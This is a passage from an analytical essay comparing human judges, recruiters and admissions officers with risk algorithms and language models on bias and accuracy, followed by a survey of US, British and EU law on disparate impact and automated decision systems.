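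The researchers then dropped the unexplained cases and fitted a new tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21, a tree at most five questions deep matched at least 85% of decisions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting a refusal would be right 82.5% of the time and the researchers had already dropped the cases that fitted badly. Before they did so, the best trees had reached about 85% for only four magistrates, although a different program had produced those trees. The result for Judge 4 is more convincing, because the tree was right about 93% of the time when grants and refusals counted equally.

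The magistrates seemed to follow different rules. Models of Judge 4 and Judge 9 gave opposite answers in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. Race was among the 15 most useful inputs for predicting the decisions of 12 magistrates, though it could have been a proxy for something the data didn't include.

Manchanda and colleagues also matched similar cases to estimate consistency. The same magistrate made the same decision in similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Manchanda and colleagues call 55% close to random guessing, but whether it is depends on how often the magistrates grant personal bonds. Two magistrates who each granted them at random in 17.5% of cases would agree 71% of the time. The low figure may therefore mean that some magistrates were much more lenient than others. Unrecorded differences between the matched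 cases would lower both percentages, so the drop from 76% to 55% is better evidence of inconsistency than either figure alone. Still, matching cases on recorded details is less reliable than assigning them to magistrates at random.

### What interviews and tests predict

If recruiters and judges differ this much, choosing them well could matter more than training them. Employers usually choose people by interviews and tests. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, combined studies of how well these methods predict job performance and concluded that the methods are still useful but considerably less predictive than psychologists had thought.

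The reason again involves selective labels. If an employer hired only people with high test scores, its employees' scores are close together, and the test looks less predictive than it would among all applicants. Researchers correct for this, but earlier reviews applied large corrections to every study. In about 80% of the studies, current employees took the test, and their employers had rarely used it to hire them. Their scores were therefore more spread out, so the large correction exaggerated the test's value.

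The table uses figures from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same planned questions. The third and fifth columns convert the paper's figures into more familiar terms, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves.

| Method | Correlation with job performance | Chance that the higher scorer of two candidates performs better | Average Black–White score gap, in standard deviations | Impact ratio if half of White applicants pass |
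|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 61% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 60% | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% | 0.32 | 0.75 |

An earlier review put cognitive ability tests at 0.51 and unstructured interviews at 0.38. Some of the new figures may be too low, because the researchers made no correction when they had no sound basis for one. A newer estimate for cognitive ability tests is lower still, at 0.23. The impact ratios are rough because some of the score gaps come from groups other than job applicants.

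The correlations behind these averages also vary between workplaces. In about one workplace in ten, the correlation for structured interviews would be below 0.18, and for unstructured interviews it would be slightly below zero, which is no better than choosing at random. Combining methods helps. Sackett and colleagues tried every combination of five common methods and found an average correlation of 0.47.

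All these figures are about overall job performance. They don't show whether interviewing recruiters before hiring them can predict which ones will treat women and men alike. An employer could find out by comparing recruiters' interview scores with their later decisions, but would need many recruiters and many decisions by each.

### Ratings of would-be judges

The American Bar Association rates nominees for federal judgeships as "well qualified", "qualified" or "not qualified". In *How Judicial Qualification Ratings May Disadvantage Minority and Female Candidates*, Sen (2014) tested whether higher-rated judges do better work.

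Sen studied the American Bar Association's ratings of 1,770 nominations to federal district courts from 1960 to 2012. According to the University of Rochester's *Women, minority judicial nominees receive lower ratings*, Black nominees were 42 percentage points less likely to get a high rating than White nominees who were nominated by the same president and had similar legal experience and similarly ranked law schools. Women were 19 percentage points less likely to get one than comparable men. The nominees' politics made no difference. Sen could not match nominees on integrity and temperament, which the association also assesses.

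If those qualities explained the lower ratings, one might expect judges with low ratings to do worse in office, but Sen found no meaningful difference in how often higher courts overturned their rulings. That is a fair challenge to the ratings, but it leaves out nominees who never became judges and so have no rulings to overturn. Nominees rated "not qualified" were 35 percentage points less likely to be confirmed, and the few who were confirmed may have had strengths that the rating missed.

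The ratings may also be too crude to predict much, because they don't distinguish among the many nominees who get the top mark. *Quality in Measurement Matters*, a later paper on nominees to appeals courts, attributes the problem to "noise" in the ratings, including the clustering of most of them at one end of the scale. According to Ballotpedia's *ABA ratings during the Trump administration*, the ABA had rated 30 nominees in President Trump's second term by February 5, 2026. It rated 21 of them "well qualified" and none "not qualified".

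Sen compared the ratings with reversals, not with how judges treated different groups, so the study doesn't show whether a rating predicts bias. Researchers could test this in courts that assign cases at random by comparing each judge's rating with the kind of unwarranted gap that Arnold and colleagues measured.

### Questions for jurors and tests of reaction time

American courts try to keep biased people off juries by questioning prospective jurors before the trial. The judge may dismiss someone who admits to a bias, and the lawyers can remove some others without giving a reason. Trial records can't show how well this works, because nobody learns whether the people removed would have judged the case unfairly. It is also hard to tell what any one juror contributed to a verdict, since jurors reach it together and usually in private. A proper test would need a mock trial in which everyone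 answers the questions and then decides the same case, including the people a court would have removed.

Questioning also works only if people know about their own bias and are willing to admit it. The Implicit Association Test, the reaction-time test that researchers adapted for language models, was meant to avoid this problem. Many people who report little prejudice show stereotypes on it. But the same person can get quite different scores on different days, so *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* concludes that the test is not useful for labeling individuals as racist or sexist, or for predicting what they will do.

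The test's defenders, including its creator Anthony Greenwald, reply that even a weak link with behavior can matter when it affects many decisions. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* describes the test's link with real discrimination as modest and says how well the test predicts a behavior depends partly on how closely it matches that behavior.

A bias test can be a poor way to choose between individual recruiters even when small biases do a lot of harm in total. Suppose the correlation between test scores and discriminatory decisions were 0.1. Of two recruiters, the one with the more biased score would discriminate more about 53% of the time, so an employer that used the test to choose between them would do little better than by tossing a coin. But a gap of 2.1 percentage points, like the one in the fictitious-application experiment, would mean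 21,000 fewer contacts for every million applications Black applicants sent.

### Training people to be less biased

Bias training is the closest human equivalent to changing a model's training data, and researchers have often tested it by asking trainees what they think. *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers* reviewed 77 studies. Only five measured whether doctors and other staff behaved differently, and none measured what happened to patients. Three of the seven randomized trials found a significant change in attitudes or behavior.

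Workplace experiments suggest that attitudes are easier to change than behavior. In *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019) tested a short online course at a large international organization. It changed some attitudes but had only limited effects on behavior. *Knowledge, Skills, and Abilities for Managing Potentially Volatile Police–Public Interactions* reports on a randomized trial of bias training in the New York City Police Department. Officers knew moderately more about implicit bias after the training, but some of that knowledge faded, and 42% said they hadn't used the training in the previous month.

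Defenders of training blame its bad reputation on poor courses. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* lists common faults, such as trying to change people's automatic associations instead of their behavior, and using courses that haven't been rigorously tested. *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work* cites a "habit-breaking" course tested on 91 students. The trained students became more aware that they might show bias unintentionally, and their scores on the implicit test fell and stayed lower for eight weeks. Two larger trials also found the increase in awareness. But awareness and test scores don't measure decisions about applicants or defendants, and such a fall in scores is unusual in these experiments.

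*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that training works best when people can practice, have clear outcomes and get feedback. Recruiters seldom have these advantages. A recruiter who wrongly rejects a good applicant will probably never hear how that person did elsewhere, because selective labels deprive both people and models of feedback.

The best evidence that training can change decisions is *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, by Arslan, Chang and colleagues. In their experiment, a telecommunications and engineering company with about 100,000 employees randomly divided its managers into three groups. Just before choosing whom to interview, managers in the first group got an email with a link to a seven-minute video in which two executives asked them to consider people from underrepresented backgrounds. The second group got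 a similar video about building effective teams, which didn't mention diversity, and the third got nothing. The experiment covered 10,433 job openings in the second half of 2022, and the analysis included managers who never watched the video.

| Effect of the diversity video, compared with no video | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Women on the shortlist | +3.0 |
| Women hired | no significant change |
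| Foreign nationals on the shortlist | +2.7 |
| Foreign nationals hired | +2.1 |

The video about effective teams had no significant effect. The diversity video generally worked better in richer countries and in the company's home country. Timing may have helped, but the video differed from ordinary training in several ways, so Arslan and colleagues can't say which difference mattered. They had planned to study race but switched to nationality because the company didn't have data on race.

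The result shows that managers can change whom they choose when senior executives ask them to, but not that they became less biased. The researchers didn't compare equally qualified applicants, so managers may have corrected an unfair preference, given more weight to diversity than before, or done what their bosses wanted. A similar uncertainty arises when a developer adds an anti-bias instruction to a model's prompt and the selection rates change.

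### What an appeal can catch

Courts also check judges through appeals. Appeals work best when the mistake is visible in the file, such as the bond form with two boxes ticked, and are much less suited to finding bias. Manchanda and colleagues note that higher courts usually defer to the original judge, which means they ask whether a decision was acceptable, even if they would have decided differently. If one magistrate refuses a personal bond that another would have granted, an appeals court might accept either decision.

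The unwarranted gap in New York appears only when someone compares thousands of cases, but an appeal usually concerns one. When a biased judge detains a defendant, the file may look just like that of someone a fair judge detained for good reason. Employers face the same difficulty when a manager checks rejections individually. Reviewing all of a judge's or recruiter's decisions together would be a better way to look for bias, if there are enough of them.

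### What is easier to measure in models, and in people

Before deploying a new model, a developer can run it on 10,000 old cases, then change one detail and run them all again. No court can test a new judge this way. Manchanda and colleagues could only estimate each magistrate's consistency from similar cases, whereas an auditor can measure a model's consistency by giving it the identical case again. An auditor can also keep a copy of the model and test it a year later, but nobody can go back and test a judge's earlier habits if they have changed.

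Some things about bias are easier to learn from people than from models, partly because people disagree. A court that replaced its judges with a single model and one threshold would lose the evidence that lenient judges provide about defendants whom stricter judges would detain, unless it released some defendants at random. Studies that used fictitious job applications also tested real employers filling real jobs, while most experiments on language models used prompts that researchers had written.

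Employers also know more about how well interviews predict job performance than about how well many newer methods do. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues still didn't have enough studies of game-based tests and automated video interviews to compare them with older methods. The pymetrics data can't fill that gap for games, because they contain no measure of job performance.

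## Studies that compare people and models on the same decisions

A court considering a model needs to know whether the model would make fewer mistakes than the court's judges. In a fair comparison, the judges and the model decide the same cases with the same information, and the same outcomes count as mistakes for both. The comparison also has to account for selective labels, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

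For a fair comparison, the people and the model also have to be equally lenient. A judge who releases only the safest half of defendants can see less misconduct than a model that releases nine in ten, even if the model is better at telling who is risky.

### Bail decisions in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared bail judges with a model that predicted what defendants would do if released. That behavior could be observed only for defendants the judges had released, a problem known as selective labels. To address it, the study relied partly on the near-random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges.

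| Per 100 defendants | Released | Released and then committed misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 90 | 16 |
| Strict judges | 80 | 12 |
| Lenient judges' releases, minus the 10 the model rates riskiest | 80 | 10 |

In the third row, the model picks ten people to detain from the 90 the lenient judges released. The researchers know how the other 80 behaved because the judges really did release them. At the strict judges' release rate, the model allows ten cases of misconduct instead of 12. But this method can only test detaining more people than the lenient judges did.

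The best-known results come from a broader simulation in which the model decides who goes to jail. The model cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. A court would have to choose between these gains or settle for part of each. The model would also release some people the judges had detained, so the figures depend on estimates of how those people would have behaved.

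According to Kleinberg and colleagues, a court could get these gains while reducing racial disparities. The reduction wouldn't be automatic. In the earlier postcode example, a model trained without race produced a gap twice as large as the recruiters' gap.

One objection is that judges may have aims besides preventing missed court dates. For example, a judge might jail someone who is likely to appear in court because of concerns about violence. Kleinberg and colleagues checked two such aims, preventing violent crime and avoiding racial inequity, and the simulated decisions did better than the judges on both. This answers the objection well for those two aims, but doesn't cover others, such as keeping a parent at home with small children.

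When a judge and a model disagree, the judge isn't always mistaken. According to Courthouse News, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The true share could be higher, but the estimate doesn't show that most judges predict badly.

### Judges who can overrule the score

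Courts that use risk scores usually let the judge make the final decision, so any gain from the scores depends on how judges use them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant. They compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm alone would have produced while releasing the same share of defendants. If a judge overrides the algorithm only because she wants to release more people, the two rates will match. If she is better than the algorithm at spotting risk, her rate will be lower.

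On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, so the judges' priorities among these outcomes don't explain them.

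The better judges seemed to make good use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offense, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

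A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would have trouble identifying them from their backgrounds. The best judges had similar demographics, politics and years of experience to the rest, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The court would have to study judges' past decisions, using an estimate of how detained defendants would have behaved.

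A recommendation can also influence judges for reasons other than the information in it. Albright (2024) compared judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright suggests that such a recommendation protects a judge's reputation if the defendant later commits a violent crime.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reviews other studies of overrides, which differ on whether human judgment reduces racial disparities. In Allegheny County, staff use a score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and White children, and staff judgment reduced it to 9%. In Kentucky, however, judges were more likely to override the recommended default with harsher bail conditions when the defendant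 was Black than when a comparable defendant was White.

After Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores. But they made exceptions for young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk, and used the scores less over time. The expected gains in public safety did not appear. In a randomized trial of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, showing it to judges had little overall effect on their decisions. A court that only shows its judges a score should therefore not expect the simulated 24.7% reduction in crime.

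### Two scores for the same college applicant

People who can overrule a model might stop its arbitrary decisions from taking effect. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* tested this in a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle.

The researchers built two models of the same type to predict who would be admitted. One was trained on the previous year's applicants, and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, but when the researchers converted the predictions to scores from 1 to 10, 73% of applicants got different scores from the two models, with an average difference of about two points among those applicants. For each application, the admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and didn't know which model it was.

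| Applicants with two different scores | Admitted |
|---|---|
| Officers saw the higher score | 4.4% |
| Officers saw the lower score | 4.0% |

The difference, 0.42 percentage points before rounding, is not statistically significant. The effect did not grow steadily with the size of the disagreement, and there was no clear effect among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model. The models' arbitrariness therefore mostly did not affect the final decisions.

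A smaller effect is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Raising the admission rate by one point, from 4% to 5%, would increase an applicant's chances by a quarter and change the outcome for about 140 of the 14,305 applicants with differing scores.

The result may also depend on how the university used the scores. They were a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and the university didn't advance or eliminate anyone on a score alone. The experiment doesn't show whether officers mostly ignored the scores or took them seriously but treated small differences as noise. If an employer rejects everyone with a score below 0.5, human judgment can't offset the score, because those applicants are rejected before a person looks at their files. Human review after scoring doesn't always help either. The paper cites *No Thoughts Just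 AI* (2025), which, according to its title, found that biased recommendations from language models alter people's hiring decisions.

The experiment also doesn't show that the officers' decisions were less arbitrary than the models', because it varied which score an officer saw but not which officer read the file.

### Recruiters and language models

Two résumé-screening experiments described earlier allow a rough comparison. The gap in favor of White names was 2.1 percentage points among the 108 large companies that received fictitious applications, and 2.12 points when Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5.

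The two gaps are almost identical, but that doesn't mean GPT-3.5 was as biased as the employers. The experiments used different jobs and résumés. Each employer also had other applicants to compare and limited time to call them, while GPT-3.5 judged one candidate at a time and could say yes to all of them. Neither experiment measured who would have done the job well, so neither can show whether recruiters or models make fewer mistakes.

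In a better test, researchers would give recruiters and models the same files from an employer's past openings and ask both to choose the same number of people. For applicants the employer hired, they could compare the choices with later performance, but they would still need to estimate how the other applicants would have performed.

### The same case before judges and language models

A hypothetical case avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because the researchers can decide in advance which ruling the law requires. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges and the model had to decide whether to uphold the conviction of a military chief who had supported an army that attacked civilians.

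The case came in four versions. A precedent supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it, and the defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war or one who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The judges gave precedent little weight and were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in another repeat of the experiment. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to act more like a federal judge, but without success. (The sympathetic defendant was also a Croat and the other a Serb, so the judges could have been reacting partly to nationality.)

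A war crimes appeal is far from a judge's normal work, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used newer models to repeat a different experiment, by Klerman and Spamann. In that experiment, the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies when a passenger sues a friend who was driving when their car crashed. Her pain and suffering are worth $750,000, but Kansas law would limit the payment to $250,000, while Nebraska law would not.

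That depends on where the court is. Wyoming courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which in this experiment was the state where both friends lived.

| Court | Accident | Friends' home state | Correct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
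| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

Each of these four versions had two variants, one with a more sympathetic passenger and one with a more sympathetic driver. The 61 federal judges had 50 minutes, both sides' arguments and the full text of the relevant cases and statutes. They chose the correct law 52% of the time, which is close to chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time. Some older models that answered without reasoning first did slightly worse than the judges. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favored the more sympathetic party.

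With 61 judges, the 95% interval around their 52% runs from roughly 39% to 65%, so chance does not explain their gap with GPT-5. But all eight versions involve the same legal question, so GPT-5's perfect score is strong evidence that it can answer that question and much weaker evidence of how it would handle other lawsuits.

It's also debatable whether the judges made mistakes. South Dakota's standard calls for judgment, so a judge might reasonably weigh the connections to each state differently. That defense is weaker for Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran also suggest that judges may depart from the written law to reach just results, and that this may help the law develop. In a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students apply rules as rigidly as the models do, and asked whether we would want law students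 to be judges.

The argument from justice fits the war crimes case better than the car crash case. If the judges had been trying to be fair to the people involved, they would presumably have ruled for the more deserving party more often, and in the car crash case they didn't.

A model unaffected by sympathy may still be affected by the quality of the legal arguments. According to an article in Scottish Legal News, argument quality swayed every major model tested in a study from Maynooth University and University College Dublin. A party who can afford a better lawyer might therefore win on the same facts, although courts should listen to good arguments. The car crash experiment couldn't detect this effect because Klerman and Spamann wrote the arguments for both sides and did not vary their quality.

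### What a few good answers predict

Even if a model does better than people on a test, an employer or court still has to predict how it will do on other cases. When examiners test people, they rely on the fact that some abilities usually occur together. Someone who can solve a hard calculus problem, for example, can almost certainly add. If a model's abilities don't occur together in the same way, examiners learn less from the same exam about what else the model can do.

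Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks.

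People didn't change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. When they did, the changes were regular enough that the researchers could train a program to predict them. The researchers used it to estimate how confident people would be in eight models, then compared that confidence with the models' actual answers. In one case, people became more confident that Llama-2 70B could do basic arithmetic after it solved an economics problem, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

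The paper also explains how a more capable model can lead to worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the first model is limited will give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. A user who decides that the second model can do all math, and gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, will get a third of them wrong.

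To measure how well people's confidence matched each model's performance, the researchers gave each question a score of

b if the model was right, and α(1 − b) if it was wrong,

where b is people's confidence in the model, from 0 to 1, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then divided the total by the highest possible total. Someone who uses a model only when at least 99% confident has an α of 99, because α/(1 + α) is then 0.99.

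| Model | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, but the worst when wrong answers counted 99 times as much. With that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The figures imply that people's average confidence in the model on those questions was around 60% for both GPT-4 and the much weaker Alpaca. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes, but people were no better at predicting them. The evidence that they were worse at it is weak, because the scores are close (0.379 and 0.392) and based on only 500 sampled pairs of questions.

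Vafa and colleagues did not ask people to predict other people's answers, so their experiment can't show that exams work better for humans than for models. A review of hiring methods by Sackett and colleagues found that exams and interviews are imperfect for humans too. The eight models are also old, and people may have since learned more about what such models can do.

Experiments on newer models give some indirect evidence that a good result on one task may not carry over to a similar one. In experiments by Karvonen and Marks, for instance, models that had treated groups almost alike began to treat them differently once the prompt described the company. Someone interviewing a human recruiter would hardly expect their treatment of Black applicants to depend on whether the instructions included text from a careers page.

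A model may also do well on an exam because it learned the answers from its training data. Posner and Saran give this as a reason for using experimental cases instead of published ones. A law student can memorize old exam papers too, but far fewer. Examiners often ask a person to explain an answer, but a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its decision, as Karvonen and Marks found with Claude 4 Sonnet.

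A model may give different answers to the same question. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to decide hypothetical legal disputes, with the randomness setting at zero. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions. One correct answer from such a model is weak evidence of how it will answer the same question next time, so an examiner needs to ask it more than once.

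## Legal and ethical standards for human and automated decisions

American federal judges take office once the President has nominated them and the Senate has confirmed them, without having to decide any test cases first. After that, legal review mostly happens only if someone complains. Some newer rules for automated systems require evidence in advance. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether these systems should have to meet a stricter standard than people.

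### When a judge must step aside

Under section 455 of title 28 of the US Code, a federal judge must withdraw from any case in which the judge's "impartiality might reasonably be questioned". The statute also lists specific grounds, such as a financial interest in the outcome or a personal bias toward one side. The judge usually makes this decision, and a higher court can review it.

A party who asks a judge to step aside doesn't have to prove actual bias. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal* (2009), a coal executive had spent $3 million to help elect a West Virginia justice, who later voted to overturn a $50 million verdict against the executive's company. The US Supreme Court held that the risk of bias was so serious that the justice should have stepped aside, whatever his real motives.

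That rule concerns ties to a particular case. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a judge's rulings alone are almost never enough to show bias. The estimates of racial gaps among New York's bail judges come from the judges' rulings, so a defendant probably could not use them to get a different judge.

### What statistics could not prove for Warren McCleskey

The Supreme Court had already considered what a pattern across many cases can prove about a single case. A Georgia jury sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a White police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. Defendants got the death penalty in 11% of cases with White victims and 1% of cases with Black victims. After adjusting for 39 other factors, the researchers found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was White.

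In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Court ruled 5–4 against McCleskey. The majority assumed the study was sound, but required him to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. It reasoned that every jury is different and weighs many facts, and that a court needs exceptionally clear proof before it infers that someone has abused the discretion that criminal law depends on.

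The majority were right that the study could not show what happened in one trial. As a rough average, a ratio of 4.3 means that if 11 of 100 defendants with White victims are sentenced to death, about three would have been if the victims had been Black. The other eight were sentenced to death because of the victim's race, but we can't tell from the figures which eight. Still, each of the 11 would have about a 73% chance of being among them, and a claimant in an ordinary civil lawsuit only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. The Court's demand for stronger proof was a choice about who should bear the risk of a mistake, and a better study would not have changed it. California made a different choice in its Racial Justice Act of 2020, which lets defendants use statistical evidence without proving intent.

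### How an employer must justify a test

In employment law, a statistical gap between groups can be enough to require an employer to justify its practices. The rule comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which Duke Power required workers to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination, even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent.

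Congress wrote a version of this rule into the Civil Rights Act of 1991. For the dispatcher model, a lawsuit would have three steps:

1. A rejected woman shows that the question about work history causes the gap between women and men.
2. The company shows that the question is job related and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the company succeeds, she can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective method with a smaller gap.

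The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 add that using a procedure with adverse impact is discrimination unless the employer has validated it, typically by showing that scores predict performance. The company could point out that its question sorted 320 of 400 past dispatchers correctly. That would be weak support because the company chose the question using those same files. The company would need results from other dispatchers.

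No agency has to approve a hiring test before an employer uses it, so validation matters mainly when someone challenges the test. The threat of a lawsuit gives employers a reason to collect evidence of the test's validity before that happens.

### The federal retreat

That threat has become weaker. Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, directed federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact liability, which is the lawyers' term for liability without proof of intent. The June 2026 opinion that called the Guidelines unconstitutional, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), also sets out how the department thinks courts should read the law:

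- An employer needs to show only that a practice is a rational, convenient or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job related.
- The person suing must show that the practice itself caused the gap, not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The person suing must also give specific evidence of an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

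The question about work history would easily pass the business-purpose test. The opinion treats a statistical gap as a way to uncover hidden intent, which makes sense when a manager invents a requirement to keep women out. This approach works poorly for a learned system, because a program that keeps whichever question best fits the data can produce a large gap that nobody intended.

The opinion's main argument is that liability for gaps between groups pushes employers to discriminate. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because White firefighters had done better than others. The city feared a lawsuit if it used the results, but the Supreme Court held that discarding them was unlawful.

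Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, rejects this in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She replies that the law forbids only unjustified gaps, protects every race and both sexes, and lets employers keep any requirement the job really needs. She cites a trucking company that had rejected women based on a test it could not show to be related to driving. Many of the women had already done such work successfully. The EEOC obtained a settlement for them in 2021.

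Part of this disagreement can be tested. Researchers could compare hiring at similar companies with and without a recent disparate-impact complaint to see whether employers respond by improving their tests or by favoring particular groups. *Ricci* and the trucking case are one example of each response. But no such study could settle whether an unjustified barrier that nobody intended is discrimination.

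The opinion does not change the statute. It lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable, according to a law firm's alert, Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Employees can therefore still sue, but the EEOC had stopped bringing disparate-impact cases even before the opinion, according to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional*. In October 2026, the commission also withdrew its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

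The EEOC voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026 to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The government's published agenda had projected that the change would take effect in January 2027, and the National Law Review reports that the EEOC did not expect it to affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. On the same day, the commission voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The EEOC had used those reports since the 1960s to look for signs of discrimination, so the two votes will make gaps harder to find and challenge.

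### Police cameras and the duty to find out

In August 2020, the English Court of Appeal faulted South Wales Police for not properly checking its facial recognition software for bias, though nobody had shown that the software was biased. The force used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face the cameras had probably scanned, challenged this use and won.

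One reason he won was that public bodies in Britain have a legal duty to consider how their actions affect equality, and the police had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with one race or sex than another. The police pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the judges replied that people also make mistakes identifying faces. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges understood why, but held that this didn't release the police from their duty.

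*Bridges* requires public bodies to investigate bias, but it doesn't set a maximum gap between groups. The police later had the National Physical Laboratory test the software. The laboratory's 2023 report found no statistically significant difference between groups at the match threshold the police used, but found differences at lower thresholds. The result therefore supports using the software only at the threshold the police used or a higher one.

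### Proof before use in Europe and in American states

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies a similar idea to private companies. It classifies many systems for hiring, public benefits, policing and courts as high-risk. Under Article 10, developers must examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires developers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions.

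These curation and testing duties leave much to the developer's judgment. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups, and most developers of hiring systems may assess their own compliance. The health-care algorithm described earlier might have met a narrow reading of Article 10, since its cost records were accurate. It would have failed only if someone had asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

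The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2, 2027, so the date that applies depends on whether that amendment is in force.

American states rely more on lawsuits and complaints. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must also tell workers and applicants about the AI. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the tools' data for four years. Whether an employer tested for bias can count as evidence in a dispute. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that called for impact assessments, but postponed it before its original start date in February 2026.

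In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, provided that the scores did not determine the sentence and that judges received written warnings about the scores' limits. The court did not require the company behind COMPAS to reveal how the scores worked.

| Decision | What the law asks for before use | What someone can do afterwards |
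|---|---|---|
| A federal judge's ruling | No test for bias | Appeal, or ask the judge to withdraw |
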